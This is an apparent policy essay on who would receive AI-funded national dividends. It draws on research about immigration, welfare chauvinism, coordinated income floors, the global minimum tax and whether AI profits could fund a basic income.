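Proposals for national AI dividends are much clearer about where the money would come from than about who would receive it. The most detailed is the bill Senator Bernie Sanders released in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would give half their shares to a public fund, which could pay out 5 percent of its value each year. The bill promises direct payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for every person "in the United States", but leaves the details to Congress. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (press release) says the fund could pay more than $1,000 to "everyone in America".

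Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of the country's roughly 340 million residents. Excluding non-citizens, who are about 7 percent of the population, would raise the payment to about $1,110. The extra $80 a year is a small gain for citizens, and $1,000 is too little to persuade many people to migrate. If the fund grew twentyfold, each person would receive about $20,000, which is roughly the cost of moving that Borjas's estimate implies for someone on the verge of leaving, and who qualifies would matter a great deal.

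Other proposals favour citizens. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI, according to the findings in the Senate bill. Manning and his co-author, Saffron Huang, discuss a national AI fund modelled on Norway's, and bonds that would pay citizens a dividend. Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed payments to "Americans" that would begin only if AI displaced workers on a large scale, as Axios reported in *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Read literally, "Americans" could exclude a permanent resident who had lost a job to AI. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed the American Equity Fund, which would pay only citizens over 18.

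## How immigration affects support for sharing wealth

Plans that limit an AI dividend to citizens may partly reflect a guess about what voters will accept. "Backlash" against immigration can mean any of three things. Some voters turn to parties that promise to admit fewer people. Some support generous benefits but want to keep them for natives or citizens, which political scientists call welfare chauvinism. Others want less redistribution for everyone, natives included. An AI dividend would fare differently in each case:

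| Reaction | Effect on an AI dividend | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting against immigration | None directly, but the party that restricts entry may also oppose the dividend | Fewer or less visible arrivals, or less political attention to them |
| Welfare chauvinism | Natives receive it and newcomers do not | A residence or work requirement that voters consider fair |
| Less redistribution for everyone | It shrinks or never starts | Changing voters' belief that newcomers take without contributing |

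Attitudes toward immigration do not always match attitudes toward giving immigrants benefits. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2022), in *Immigration and Redistribution*, surveyed people in six rich countries. Americans were the most likely to say immigration was not a problem, but the least likely to say immigrants should qualify for benefits within three years of arriving.

### Thinking about immigrants

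The survey took place in early 2018 and covered 22,506 non-immigrants in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. In every country people greatly overestimated the number of immigrants. On average, Americans guessed that legal immigrants made up 36 percent of their country's population, and Italians guessed 26 percent. The true figure in both countries was 10 percent. Offering Americans money for accurate answers did not make their guesses more accurate, so carelessness probably does not explain the errors.

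To find out whether immigration affects support for redistribution, Alesina and colleagues varied the order of the questions at random. Half the respondents answered questions about immigrants before those about taxes and spending, and half answered them afterwards. Neither group received any new information. These are the results for people who saw no other experimental material:

| Answer | Redistribution questions first | Change when immigration came first |
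|---|---|---|
| Preferred tax rate on the top 1 percent | 37.1% | −1.9 points |
| Preferred tax rate on the bottom half | 10.9% | +0.9 points |
| Preferred share of the budget for social spending | 29.5% | −0.5 points |
| Preferred share of the budget for education | 16.0% | +0.4 points |
| Consider inequality a serious problem | 59% | −2.8 points |
| Promise more than the median gift to charity | 47% | −4.8 points |

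The gifts involved real money, because each person had to promise part of a possible $1,000 lottery prize to charities for people on low incomes. Asking about redistribution first did not change people's views of immigration, which supports the idea that views of immigration affect support for redistribution rather than the reverse.

The effects are modest. Alesina and colleagues point out that the change in answers about the top tax rate equals about 90 percent of the gap between left-wing and right-wing respondents, but this is partly because the two sides gave similar answers. On whether inequality is a serious problem, the change was only 11 percent of the gap. The experiment measured opinions within minutes of the reminder, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

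The belief that immigrants take advantage of the welfare system was the strongest predictor of opposition to redistribution. When that belief was one standard deviation stronger, support for redistribution was 0.11 standard deviations lower. For the belief that immigrants are poor, unemployed or badly educated, support was 0.08 standard deviations lower. The perceived number of immigrants had only a slight association with support, and people who thought immigrants were culturally distant were, if anything, a little more supportive of redistribution.

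These are correlations, and someone who already dislikes welfare may find it convenient to believe immigrants abuse it. An American experiment, *Social Welfare Attitudes and Immigrants as a Target Population* (2020), tested what leads people to assume that a social programme will benefit immigrants. According to PoliSciData's summary of the results, *Immigrants as Social Welfare Targets*, warnings about cost strengthened that assumption, but warnings about cultural or demographic change did not.

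The tax and spending questions in the six-country survey did not let people choose generous benefits for natives alone. Some respondents who wanted less redistribution after thinking about immigrants may therefore have been welfare chauvinists who would have supported a citizens-only scheme.

Guerra and Harrington (2025), in *Does anti-immigrant sentiment decrease support for redistribution*, found no evidence that people under-report more of their income when the tax on it helps immigrants. They paid people in Italy, Denmark and Britain to count letters in a text, then asked them to report their earnings, which were taxed at 30 percent. The tax went to the Red Cross to help unemployed people. One group was told that the recipients would be natives, another that they would be immigrants, and a third was not told their origin. Participants could under-report, with a 5 percent risk of an audit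 and a fine. The recipients' origin made no statistically significant difference to reporting, either in a pilot with 273 people or in the main experiment with 1,060.

Fear of a fine and a habit of honesty also affect how much people report, so the task is a less direct measure of support for redistribution than a question about tax rates. With 1,060 people divided between three versions, the experiment could also have missed effects as small as those in the six-country survey. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that most people will refuse to pay once they know the money goes to immigrants.

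### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Researchers have also compared countries to see whether support for social programmes is lower where there are more immigrants. In 2022 the sociologist Nate Breznau and co-authors published a project in which 73 teams tested this idea with the same international survey data and reached widely different results. Of more than 1,200 estimates, about a quarter showed that immigration significantly reduced support, about a sixth that it increased support, and the rest no significant effect.

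One likely reason is that the data contain less information than their size suggests. Thousands of people answered the survey, but everyone surveyed in the same country and year is assigned the same national immigration rate. A comparison of 20 countries in two years has at most 40 different rates, so leaving out one country or adding one control can change the result.

In early 2026 George Borjas, who proposed the welfare magnet hypothesis, and Breznau argued that ideology also influenced the teams' results. They analysed 158 researchers in 71 of the teams and reported that those who favoured immigration were more likely to find that it increased support for social programmes, while those who opposed it tended to find that it reduced support.

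Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl dispute this, according to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. A simple comparison shows almost no link between a team's views and its results. The link appears only after adjusting for academic discipline, an adjustment that Borjas and Breznau did not justify. Their classification of disciplines also put four teams in categories of their own, which removed those teams from the estimate. The link disappears under classifications that keep them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis, and the link was significant only in the original version and two close variants.

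Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the accusation of a coding error is false, that they had acknowledged the limits of a small sample, and that they see no reason to change their conclusions. Even without a coding error, a result that depends on one unexplained adjustment is weak evidence of bias. The result doesn't show that researchers are neutral either, because 71 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

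It is also unclear which result a biased researcher would want. A commenter on the Stats and Society post noted that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes. Whoever is right about the role of ideology, the teams' results do not support a confident claim that immigration erodes the welfare state.

### Asylum seekers and British elections

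The evidence that immigration affects votes is stronger. *A More Conservative Country* (Fasani, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) studies Britain's policy of sending asylum seekers who need housing to different parts of the country without letting them choose where. Local and central government bargained over the numbers, so areas that took many people might already have differed politically from areas that took few. To account for this, the researchers predicted the numbers from features of each area's public housing that predated the policy.

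In UK local elections between 2004 and 2019, when the number of asylum seekers in an area rose by one standard deviation of that area's usual variation, the rise shifted the margin between the Conservatives and Labour by 3.1 percentage points toward the Conservatives. If the Conservatives gained as much as Labour lost, a tie at 40 percent each would become about 41.5 to 38.5. National elections and the Brexit vote shifted similarly. The anti-EU party UKIP also gained, though that result was less robust.

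Voters moved to the right without becoming more hostile to foreigners. Conservative members of parliament from the affected areas talked more about asylum and migration, but their tone did not change systematically. Fasani and colleagues conclude that asylum became more important to voters, and that this influenced their choice of party.

Voting based on immigration can reduce redistribution even if nobody wants less of it. Suppose a voter wants both generous benefits and tight borders, but no party offers both. The voter will choose the left while benefits matter more, but may switch to a party that cuts benefits if asylum becomes more important. In Britain, Conservative-led governments after 2010 restricted immigration and also cut benefits for working-age people.

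### Support for a basic income that includes immigrants

In 2003, Ann-Helén Bay and Axel West Pedersen ran an early experiment on this question in Norway, published as *The Limits of Social Solidarity* (2006). They asked Norwegians about a basic income and then introduced arguments about immigration. Support was high at first but sensitive to those arguments, according to their paper *Popular support for a basic income among Norwegian voters*. When they repeated the experiment in 2021, they expected a weaker effect because several studies suggested that Norwegians had become more tolerant. Norwegian attitudes to immigration have since become less favourable, returning to roughly where they were before the war in Ukraine.

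Elsewhere in Europe, many supporters of a basic income would also restrict immigrants' access to benefits. Diermeier and Niehues (2022), in *The difficulties of universal redistribution in times of welfare chauvinism*, used a 2016 European survey in which 70 percent of Hungarians and 38 percent of Swedes supported a basic income. Among the Hungarian supporters, fewer than 7 percent would give immigrants benefits after a year's residence alone. Half of the German supporters would require immigrants to have worked and paid taxes for a year, and nearly a quarter would require citizenship. Across 20 countries, about two thirds of supporters wanted significant conditions on immigrants' access.

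The survey had separate questions on basic income and on immigrants' access to benefits, so it does not show that people would put the same conditions on a basic income. Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont (2019) tested this directly in *Citizens’ Opinions About Basic Income Proposals Compared* by showing people in Finland and Switzerland schemes whose features varied at random. Finns supported basic income more than the Swiss did, but people in both countries tended to prefer schemes that were more generous and restricted foreigners' access. Such welfare chauvinism gives politicians a reason to offer a large dividend to citizens rather than a smaller one to everybody.

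Surveys may also exaggerate support for basic income. *Who's in for no strings* argues that people who approve of it when asked about it alone may still prefer a different policy, and that they object to basic income being universal and unconditional.

Some welfare chauvinists, people who want to restrict immigrants' access to benefits, do not dislike immigrants. Diermeier and Niehues identify a group who think immigration is good for the economy and culture but want strict conditions on immigrants' benefits. They seem to worry that people will claim without having contributed. A work requirement might satisfy them but not someone who objects to immigrants as such. *Adding economic insult to chauvinistic injury* describes experiments in Germany, Sweden and Britain in which people wanted lower unemployment benefits for immigrants than for natives. The gap remained after the researchers allowed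 for prejudices about immigrants' work ethic and experience.

Excluding newcomers from benefits may make voters more willing to let them in. *Do immigrants at bay keep the xenophobes away*, an experiment in the United States and Switzerland, varied the rights that new immigrants would receive. Restricting their welfare rights significantly reduced opposition to admitting them. A residence requirement could therefore ease two of the three reactions at once, but it would create the unfairness to newcomers that Howard and others object to.

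### Universal and means-tested benefits

A benefit that goes to everyone may be less vulnerable to hostility towards immigrants, because natives would lose their own payments if it were cut. The Loop's *How welfare policy affects immigration attitudes* adds that means tests divide society into those who receive benefits and those who don't, which may encourage people to see immigrants as outsiders.

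Britain provided a good test in 2013, when the government began to withdraw child benefit from families with a high earner. Soon afterwards, the polling company YouGov showed each of 3,600 people one of four descriptions of the benefit. The descriptions called it either universal or means-tested, and either mentioned a growing number of immigrant recipients or did not. People chose whether to abolish, reduce, keep or expand the benefit, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 to 4.

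Mentioning immigrants lowered average support by 0.46 points when the benefit was means-tested and by 0.29 points, about a third less, when it was universal. Without the mention, the means-tested version was more popular, perhaps because the question reminded people of spending cuts. With the mention, the two versions were about equally popular, so making the benefit universal gave it no overall advantage. The mention had little effect on people who thought that claimants worked hard enough.

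Diermeier and Niehues found a similar difference between existing programmes. People with anti-immigrant views were less willing than others to support the unemployed but more willing to support the elderly, whom they probably pictured as natives. Those who welcomed immigration but wanted strict conditions also opposed help for the unemployed, but their views on supporting the elderly were like everyone else's. Programmes for working-age people therefore face opposition from both groups.

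A basic income from AI profits might be popular because everyone would receive it, as with child benefit, but it might also draw the criticism made of unemployment benefits, that recipients have not earned the money through work. If most natives also lived on transfers, it would be harder to argue that immigrants had not contributed. Voters might then care less about work and more about citizenship, or argue that their parents and grandparents had built the economy that produced the wealth.

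A dividend from a fixed fund would also make the cost of each newcomer easier to see. If a fund paid $20,000 a year to each of 340 million residents, 3.4 million more recipients would reduce each person's annual payment by about $200. In the six-country survey, the perceived number of immigrants was only weakly related to support for redistribution. That number might matter more if people could see its effect on their own payment every year.

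### Arrivals, speed, visibility and beliefs

Reducing migration should reduce backlash if voters are reacting to the arrivals themselves. But if they are reacting to what they hear and believe about immigration, the backlash could be just as strong even if a country admitted half as many people.

Immigration influences votes in some places. Christian Dustmann, Kristine Vasiljeva and Anna Piil Damm (2019) studied Denmark's near-random placement of refugees and found that municipalities that received more refugees voted more for anti-immigration parties, except in the largest cities, where the effect was the opposite. Marco Tabellini (2020) showed that European immigration to American cities in the early twentieth century provoked a political backlash even though it brought economic gains. Preventing economic harm may therefore not be enough to prevent hostility.

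The British evidence suggests that how visible immigrants are, or what kind of support they receive, matters as well as how many arrive. Asylum seekers who gave up subsidised housing and found their own place to live had no detectable effect on elections. They may have settled where residents were already used to immigrants, or attracted less notice because the government had not placed them there. Voters may also have objected more to the housing subsidy than to the people. The results don't show which of these explanations is right.

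The speed of change may affect the three reactions differently. Daniel Hopkins (2010) found that US communities were most hostile when immigration rose suddenly while national politicians and media were talking about it. But David Brady and Ryan Finnigan (2014) found that in 17 rich democracies, a rapid rise in the foreign-born share tended to go with more support for social policy. Both findings can be true, because people who feel threatened by immigration may want both fewer immigrants and more protection for themselves.

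People's beliefs about immigrants follow local conditions only loosely. In the survey by Alesina and colleagues, people in regions with 1 percentage point more immigrants overestimated the national share by an extra 0.2 points. Where immigrants' unemployment was 1 point higher, people's estimate of it was about 0.6 points higher. But people in the countries with the most immigrants, such as Sweden, tended to make the smallest errors. Across twelve rich countries, welfare chauvinism was no more common where immigrants relied more on benefits.

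Correcting false beliefs about immigrants has had mixed results. Alesina and colleagues showed some people a short video on the true number of immigrants, and others a video on where immigrants come from. Neither video raised support for redistribution, perhaps because any mention of immigration reminds people of what they dislike about it. A third video, about a hard-working immigrant, did somewhat better but did not fully offset the effect of that reminder. People with the least accurate beliefs were also the least willing to pay to learn the facts.

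*Misperceptions, attitudes and preferences for inmigrant integration* (2024) reports that giving people figures on immigrants' use of public services increased support for helping immigrants integrate through redistributive policies. Telling people in general terms that immigration does not harm the labour market had no effect. Unlike figures on the number of immigrants, figures on their use of services address the belief that immigrants take more than their share.

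In an experiment with about 2,000 people in Japan, Tomoko Matsumoto and Daiki Kishishita told some of them about immigrants' contributions to the healthcare system, PureSource News reported in June 2026. The information raised support for high-income immigrants but lowered it for low-income immigrants, perhaps because it reminded people that poorer immigrants pay less. In an economy with few jobs, many newcomers would be among those who pay less.

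If fewer immigrants arrived, the most likely effect would therefore be less anti-immigration voting, mainly in places where people would have noticed the arrivals. Welfare chauvinism and support for redistribution are less likely to change, because they depend more on what people believe about immigrants already in the country. A government that cut migration but kept campaigning on it might keep voters concerned about the issue.

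### Where support survived

Many European countries took in large numbers of immigrants without dismantling their welfare states. A 2019 study by Clara Fenwick, cited by Allen and colleagues, found that higher immigration in European countries between 1990 and 2010 led to greater welfare effort, a measure that combines social spending with the generosity of benefits. She attributes this to governments protecting voters against the insecurity that immigration and globalisation brought. Including benefit levels makes the finding more persuasive, because spending also rises when populations age and so would not by itself show that voters had remained generous.

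Opposition may also become more intense without spreading. *Sceptics of welfare schemes don't increase with more immigrants* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2022) describes research which found that people who disliked other ethnic groups were more opposed to helping those in need where diversity was higher, but were no more common there. People without this prejudice remained supportive, including of help for immigrants. A determined minority can still change policy if it decides close elections, as Britain's asylum results suggest it might.

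After the Second World War, West Germany took in about eight million displaced people, who were poorer on average than the existing population. Arnaud Chevalier and co-authors found in 2018 that cities with more of them raised some taxes and shifted spending in response, partly because the newcomers could vote. The newcomers were ethnic Germans who spoke the language and held citizenship, so the case is a poor guide to how voters would treat foreigners. But it shows that a large and sudden arrival of poor people need not reduce redistribution when they have political rights.

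Most of these countries already had large welfare states when immigration rose. Goul Andersen (2006), in *Immigration, Solidarity and Citizenship*, suggests that diversity may make it difficult to build a welfare state but that keeping one is far less difficult. People who already receive a benefit have a reason to defend it, whoever else receives it. No country yet has a large AI dividend, so there would be no recipients to defend it when voters first argued about whether to include immigrants.

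## What harmonised income floors could mean

Countries that worry about attracting migrants with a generous dividend could set their income floors together instead of alone. Governments and philosophers have proposed three quite different ways to do it:

- Equal shares: each country sets its floor at the same percentage of its own median income.
- Equal purchasing power: each country guarantees enough money to buy the same goods.
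- A common fund: countries pay into one fund, which pays everyone the same dividend.

Two hypothetical countries have 10 million people each. The median income, adjusted for price differences, is $50,000 in one and $2,000 in the other. In each, a tenth of the people have no income and the rest earn the median. The richer country already guarantees an income of $25,000, and the poorer one guarantees nothing.

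| Arrangement | Floor in richer country | Floor in poorer country | Gap for people with no other income | Gap for median earners, before tax | Yearly transfer to poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| Equal shares, at 50% of the median | $25,000 | $1,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| Equal purchasing power, at a low level | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $48,000 | $0 |
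| Equal purchasing power, at a high level | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $232 billion |
| Common fund paying $1,000 | $25,000 | $1,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 | $9 billion |
| Common fund paying $10,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $48,000 | $92 billion |

Equal shares leave in place 96 percent of the gap between the poorest people in the two countries and do nothing for workers. The poorer country can afford this floor, which costs $1 billion a year, or about 6 percent of its total income. The floor helps a million people there, but someone who moved to the richer country and qualified for its floor would still be $24,000 better off.

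Giving both floors equal purchasing power closes the gap between them, but the consequences depend on the level. A common floor of $1,000 would require the richer country to take $24,000 a year from each of its poorest residents. At $25,000, the transfer would exceed half of the richer country's income. It would cost less in practice because prices are lower in poor countries. If prices there were 40 percent of those in the richer country, the transfer would be about $93 billion, still a fifth of the richer country's income. With a $25,000 floor, nobody in the poorer country would gain from a job that paid less than that.

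In the common fund, each country contributes the same percentage of its income. A $1,000 dividend requires 4.3 percent of income, so the richer country pays in $19 billion and its residents get $10 billion back. The dividend adds the same amount to everyone's income, so only the tax that funds it narrows the income gap between workers. A 4.3 percent tax narrows the gap by 4.3 percent, to about $45,900. A $10,000 dividend would narrow it to about $27,500, but would take 43 percent of everyone's income.

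Suppose the richer country can collect $20 billion a year from its AI companies. If it keeps the money, each of its residents gets $2,000 and the gap between median earners grows to $50,000. If it shares the money equally with the poorer country, each resident of both countries gets $1,000 and the gap stays at $48,000. An equal dividend would stop AI profits from widening the gap but would not narrow it.

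### The race to the bottom

The main argument for coordination is that countries acting alone may undercut each other. In *Basic Income in a Globalized Economy*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght describe two pressures. Countries cut taxes to keep high earners and companies from leaving, and they cut benefits to deter people who might claim them. A government may do either before anyone moves, if it expects people to. Van Parijs and Vanderborght add that employers increase the pressure if they settle where the same wage bill gives their staff more take-home pay.

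Suppose two countries each pay $10,000 a year to 100,000 claimants, which costs them $1 billion each. One cuts its benefit to $9,000, and 8,000 of its claimants move to the other. The first country now spends $828 million and the second $1.08 billion. If the second country makes the same cut and those claimants go back, each country again has 100,000 claimants and spends $900 million. All 200,000 claimants now receive $1,000 a year less than they did at the start. An agreement to pay at least $10,000 would have prevented both cuts.

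There is good evidence that governments compete on tax. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999 and found that when other countries cut their corporate tax rates by 1 percentage point, a government typically cut its own by about 0.7 points. Governments also compete for well-paid workers. In 1991 Denmark introduced a low flat tax for highly paid foreigners during their first years in the country. Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the number of highly paid foreigners in Denmark. Several other European countries offer similar tax breaks.

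The evidence on benefits is weaker. David Figlio, Van Kolpin and William Reid found in 1999 that American states changed their welfare payments when neighbouring states changed theirs, and responded more to cuts than to increases. Craig Volden found in 2002 that states rarely raced to cut payments but were slow to raise them, so inflation reduced the payments' value. In Europe, Denmark's newspaper advertisements in Lebanon in 2015 were plainly meant to send refugees elsewhere. The longer waiting periods in Britain, Sweden and Denmark may have the same purpose, but governments could also have introduced them to please voters at home.

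Total social spending rose as a share of GDP between 1990 and 2020 in the 19 rich countries that Guzi and Mýtna Kureková studied, partly because populations aged. Governments can cut benefits for newcomers without cutting everyone else's, so competition over migrants may lower the income floor only for migrants. A race to the bottom on tax is the greater danger to an AI dividend, because it would reduce the money available for everyone.

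### A global basic income

Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue that if nations can no longer redistribute income because taxpayers and claimants can move, redistribution should become global. They think a global scheme would have to be very simple, since people across the world would never agree on a detailed list of needs and conditions. Earlier proposals included the philosopher Thomas Pogge's tax on natural resources and the economist Myron Frankman's worldwide progressive income tax.

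Van Parijs and Vanderborght prefer to raise the money from carbon emissions. An international body would cap emissions, auction permits up to the cap, and divide the proceeds equally among everyone in the world. They argue that the atmosphere can absorb only so much carbon and that everyone has an equal claim to this capacity. The same argument could apply to AI if, as Yelizarova holds, companies built it from public data and shared human knowledge, though it is harder to say how much of an AI company's profit comes from those sources.

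They would pay individuals directly, because governments might exaggerate their populations or keep the money. To make the scheme manageable, they suggest starting with people over 60 or 65. Their figures, from 2010, allow a rough test of how this would change who gains. For every $100 the auction raised, each region would pay or receive these net amounts if the cost fell in proportion to its emissions:

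| Region | Dividend for everyone | Dividend for people over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −$15.30 | −$12.40 |
| European Union | −$6.30 | +$2.60 |
| China | −$1.80 | −$0.60 |
| Africa | +$11.20 | −$3.20 |

Van Parijs and Vanderborght conclude that 65 would be the wrong age, because Africa would pay Europe. But they give Africa only 0.4 percent of the world's over-65s, which must be a mistake. About 3.5 percent of Africa's billion people were over 65 in 2010, or roughly 7 percent of the world total. With that figure, Africa would gain about $3.40, still less than a third of its gain from a dividend for everyone.

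Some countries can get payments to individuals more easily than others. Carnegie Council's *Five International Questions for the National Basic Income Debates* (2008) notes that Namibia's universal pension reaches 98 percent of its elderly population, although they live far apart. Other countries do not know how many people they have or where those people live. Money from abroad would do little there until they had the records and payment systems to distribute it.

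### The Euro-dividend and the Eurostipendium

Because no world institution could run such a scheme yet, Van Parijs and Vanderborght suggest starting with the European Union. Their Euro-dividend would come from a common fund and pay every resident about $100 a month in the countries with the highest living costs. Residents elsewhere would get less, so that payments had equal purchasing power, and the amounts would converge as prices did. National benefits would continue alongside it. People would receive part of their income, and companies would pay part of their tax, wherever they were in the Union, so a government would gain less by undercutting its neighbours.

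They considered four sources of money:

- Farm subsidies and regional aid would pay little more than €10 a month per person, and some of that spending serves other purposes.
- An energy tax could raise more, but people in cold countries would pay extra for staying where their ancestors lived.
- Income tax would require governments to agree on what counts as income, including how to treat mortgages and couples.
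- Value added tax (VAT), which consumers pay on most purchases, already has a common definition across the Union and pays for part of its budget.

They chose VAT, perhaps with a small energy tax. VAT takes a larger share of income from people who spend everything they earn, but the dividend can make up for this. At a 20 percent rate, someone who spends $600 a month before tax pays $120 in VAT, which a monthly dividend of $120 would cover.

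Even a modest payment would be expensive. In 2013 Van Parijs proposed an average of €200 a month and calculated that funding it would require a VAT of about 20 percent, on top of existing national taxes unless governments reduced them. The total would be close to a tenth of the EU's GDP. VAT would also raise little from AI wealth outside Europe, because European consumers would pay most of it.

Philippe Schmitter and Michael Bauer proposed a cheaper scheme in 2001. Their Eurostipendium would pay about $100 a month to every EU citizen whose income was below a third of the EU average, a threshold of about $450 a month at the time. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reject it for three reasons.

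The payment would trap people in poverty. Someone earning $440 a month would have $540 with the stipend, but a $20 raise would end the stipend and leave them $80 a month worse off. The payment would also reward countries for inequality. If two countries had the same average income, the more unequal one would have more people below the line and receive more money, and a government that reduced poverty would lose funding. Finally, officials in every member state would have to measure income the same way, including whether to count home-grown food or a partner's wages.

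Schmitter and Bauer could fix the poverty trap by withdrawing the stipend gradually, say by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned. The other two problems would remain. But if a tenth of the population qualified, means testing could pay each of them ten times as much as a universal dividend with the same budget.

### Floors that already exist

Several governments and international bodies have already agreed on common floors, though only one of these schemes moves money to poorer places:

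| Scheme | What members share | Who pays | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU recommendation on minimum income, 2023 | A target for minimum incomes by 2030 | Each member state | No |
| US Supplemental Security Income, 1974 | One payment rate for poor elderly, blind and disabled people | Federal government | Yes |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) social protection floors, 2012 | Basic health care and income security at every age | Mainly each country | No |
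| Global minimum tax, 2021 | A 15 percent minimum tax on large multinationals | The companies | In countries that adopt it |

The EU recommendation follows the equal-shares approach. It asks governments to raise minimum incomes at least to the national poverty line, normally 60 percent of median income, or to a similar standard such as the cost of essential goods. In the two-country example, the 60 percent line would be $30,000 in one country and $1,200 in the other. The recommendation is looser than the single European minimum income that De Giorgi and Pellizzari proposed.

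The ILO's floors are less uniform, because each country decides what level of income counts as basic. Even so, many countries cannot afford them. The ILO estimated in 2024 that low-income countries would have to spend an extra 52 percent of their GDP each year to provide them, health care included.

Supplemental Security Income comes closest to a common fund. When it began, the US federal government paid a single person $140 a month in every state, replacing state programmes with widely varying rates. The money comes from federal taxes, so richer states help pay for poorer ones. States may add to it, which means differences remain above the floor, and the same payment buys more in Mississippi than in New York. (The Swiss benefit guidelines also set a common rate, but without common funding.)

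President Nixon had also wanted a federal floor for poor families with children, but the Senate rejected it. States kept control of those benefits, so California could pay much more than Texas when Borjas studied immigrants' choice of state. Even in a country with one legislature and one tax system, lawmakers agreed to a common floor only for people who weren't expected to work.

### How the global minimum tax works

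The global minimum tax is the most ambitious recent attempt to stop countries from undercutting one another, though it sets a floor under taxes rather than incomes. More than 135 countries agreed to it in 2021, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. It applies to multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million. Reuters' *More than 145 countries agree on update to global minimum tax deal* reports that over 65 countries had begun implementing it by October 2025.

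If a company pays less than 15 percent tax in some country, three taxes can make up the difference. The country where it earned the profit may collect first. If that country doesn't, the company's home country may, and if neither does, other countries where it operates may. A tax haven therefore gains nothing by staying below 15 percent, since another government would collect the difference.

In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, objecting that it gave other countries power over American income. A compromise a year later exempted American multinationals from the second and third taxes. Countries can still tax the profits those companies earn within their borders, as Milin and Georges explain in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*.

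The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, with a rate of 12.6 to 14 percent, but it pools profits from all countries. Milin and Georges imagine a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. If both systems charged 15 percent, the global rule would add $15 in tax because it applies to each country separately. The American rule would add only $10 because it applies to the combined $200, on which the company has already paid $20. Pooling therefore leaves companies a reason to keep some profits in tax havens. The countries involved will review the compromise by 2029.

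The tax has nonetheless changed how havens behave. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains in revenue from it. Speck asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives instead. The havens' expected gains also show that setting a minimum tax rate leaves open who should get the revenue. Most of it goes to places where companies record profits, and few of those places have many poor people.

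A minimum benefit would be harder to enforce than a minimum corporate tax. If one country taxes a company too lightly, another can collect the difference, but a country that tops up another's low benefits has to spend its own money.

### What a floor would cost

A very low worldwide income floor is affordable. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that reducing the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day to 1 percent would cost $304 billion a year. That is 0.28 percent of world GDP, or 0.47 percent of the GDP of the mostly rich countries in the OECD. Those countries gave 0.21 percent of world GDP in foreign aid in 2023, and aid has fallen sharply since.

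If officials knew exactly how poor every household was, they could raise all poor households to the minimum for about 0.08 percent of world GDP. Because officials don't know this, economists used household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 percent of the world's poorest people, to train a model that predicts how much a family consumes and sets its payment accordingly. The model uses things an official can check, such as what the family's house is made of. Its predictions are often wrong, so some money goes to people who don't need it and some poor families get more than they need to reach the minimum.

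In these 34 countries, the targeted payments would cost $211 billion, while paying everyone a basic income equal to the poverty line would cost about $1.1 trillion. Targeting saves the least in some of the poorest countries, where nearly everyone would qualify. A basic income could be sensible there, since it needs no targeting model and gives nobody a reason to hide what they own.

Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* calls a similar estimate "a rounding error", and for rich countries' budgets it nearly is. But the payments would average 16 percent of the receiving countries' GDP, more than double the aid those countries received in 2023. So much foreign money could push up their exchange rates and hurt exporters, though recipients' spending might help local businesses. In one experiment in rural Kenya, each dollar given out raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

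Many poor countries could not pay for this themselves. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (2024) cites a finding by Chris Hoy and Andy Sumner that countries with GDP below $2,000 per person could not end extreme poverty even if they taxed all income above $10 a day at nearly 50 percent. The poorer country in the example is close to the $2,000 threshold.

A floor of $2.15 a day is only $785 a year, which would close about 3 percent of the gap with a $25,000 floor in a rich country. Paying $1,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would take $8.2 trillion, about 7 percent of world GDP and 27 times the cost of ending extreme poverty.

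### Whether AI profits could pay for it

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI would have to be to fund a basic income in the United States from its profits. The payment is $12,000 a year for each adult, or about 11 percent of GDP. His model assumes that AI creates no new jobs. The government's income from AI, as a share of GDP, is

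public share × (1 − operating costs) × share of GDP that goes to owners of capital

The public share is the part of AI profits the government takes through tax or ownership. Nayebi sets it at 14.5 percent, roughly the effective rate of US corporate tax. He finds that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation, a level it might reach between about 2028 and 2052. If the government took a third of the profits, three times as productive would be enough.

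The result for today's tax rate cannot be right, because the threshold of about five implies capital income of roughly one and a half times GDP, and owners of capital cannot receive more than the whole of GDP. If operating costs take half of AI's gross income, as in Nayebi's low-cost case, the government would get at most 0.145 × 0.5 × 1, or 7.25 percent of GDP, even if workers earned nothing. That is well short of 11 percent, however capable AI becomes.

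With a public share of one third, the sum is possible, but owners of capital would need to receive about two thirds of GDP, compared with roughly 40 percent in the United States today. So the formula supports a different conclusion from Nayebi's. A government that wants to fund a large basic income from AI must first decide to take a much larger share of the profits, however good AI becomes.

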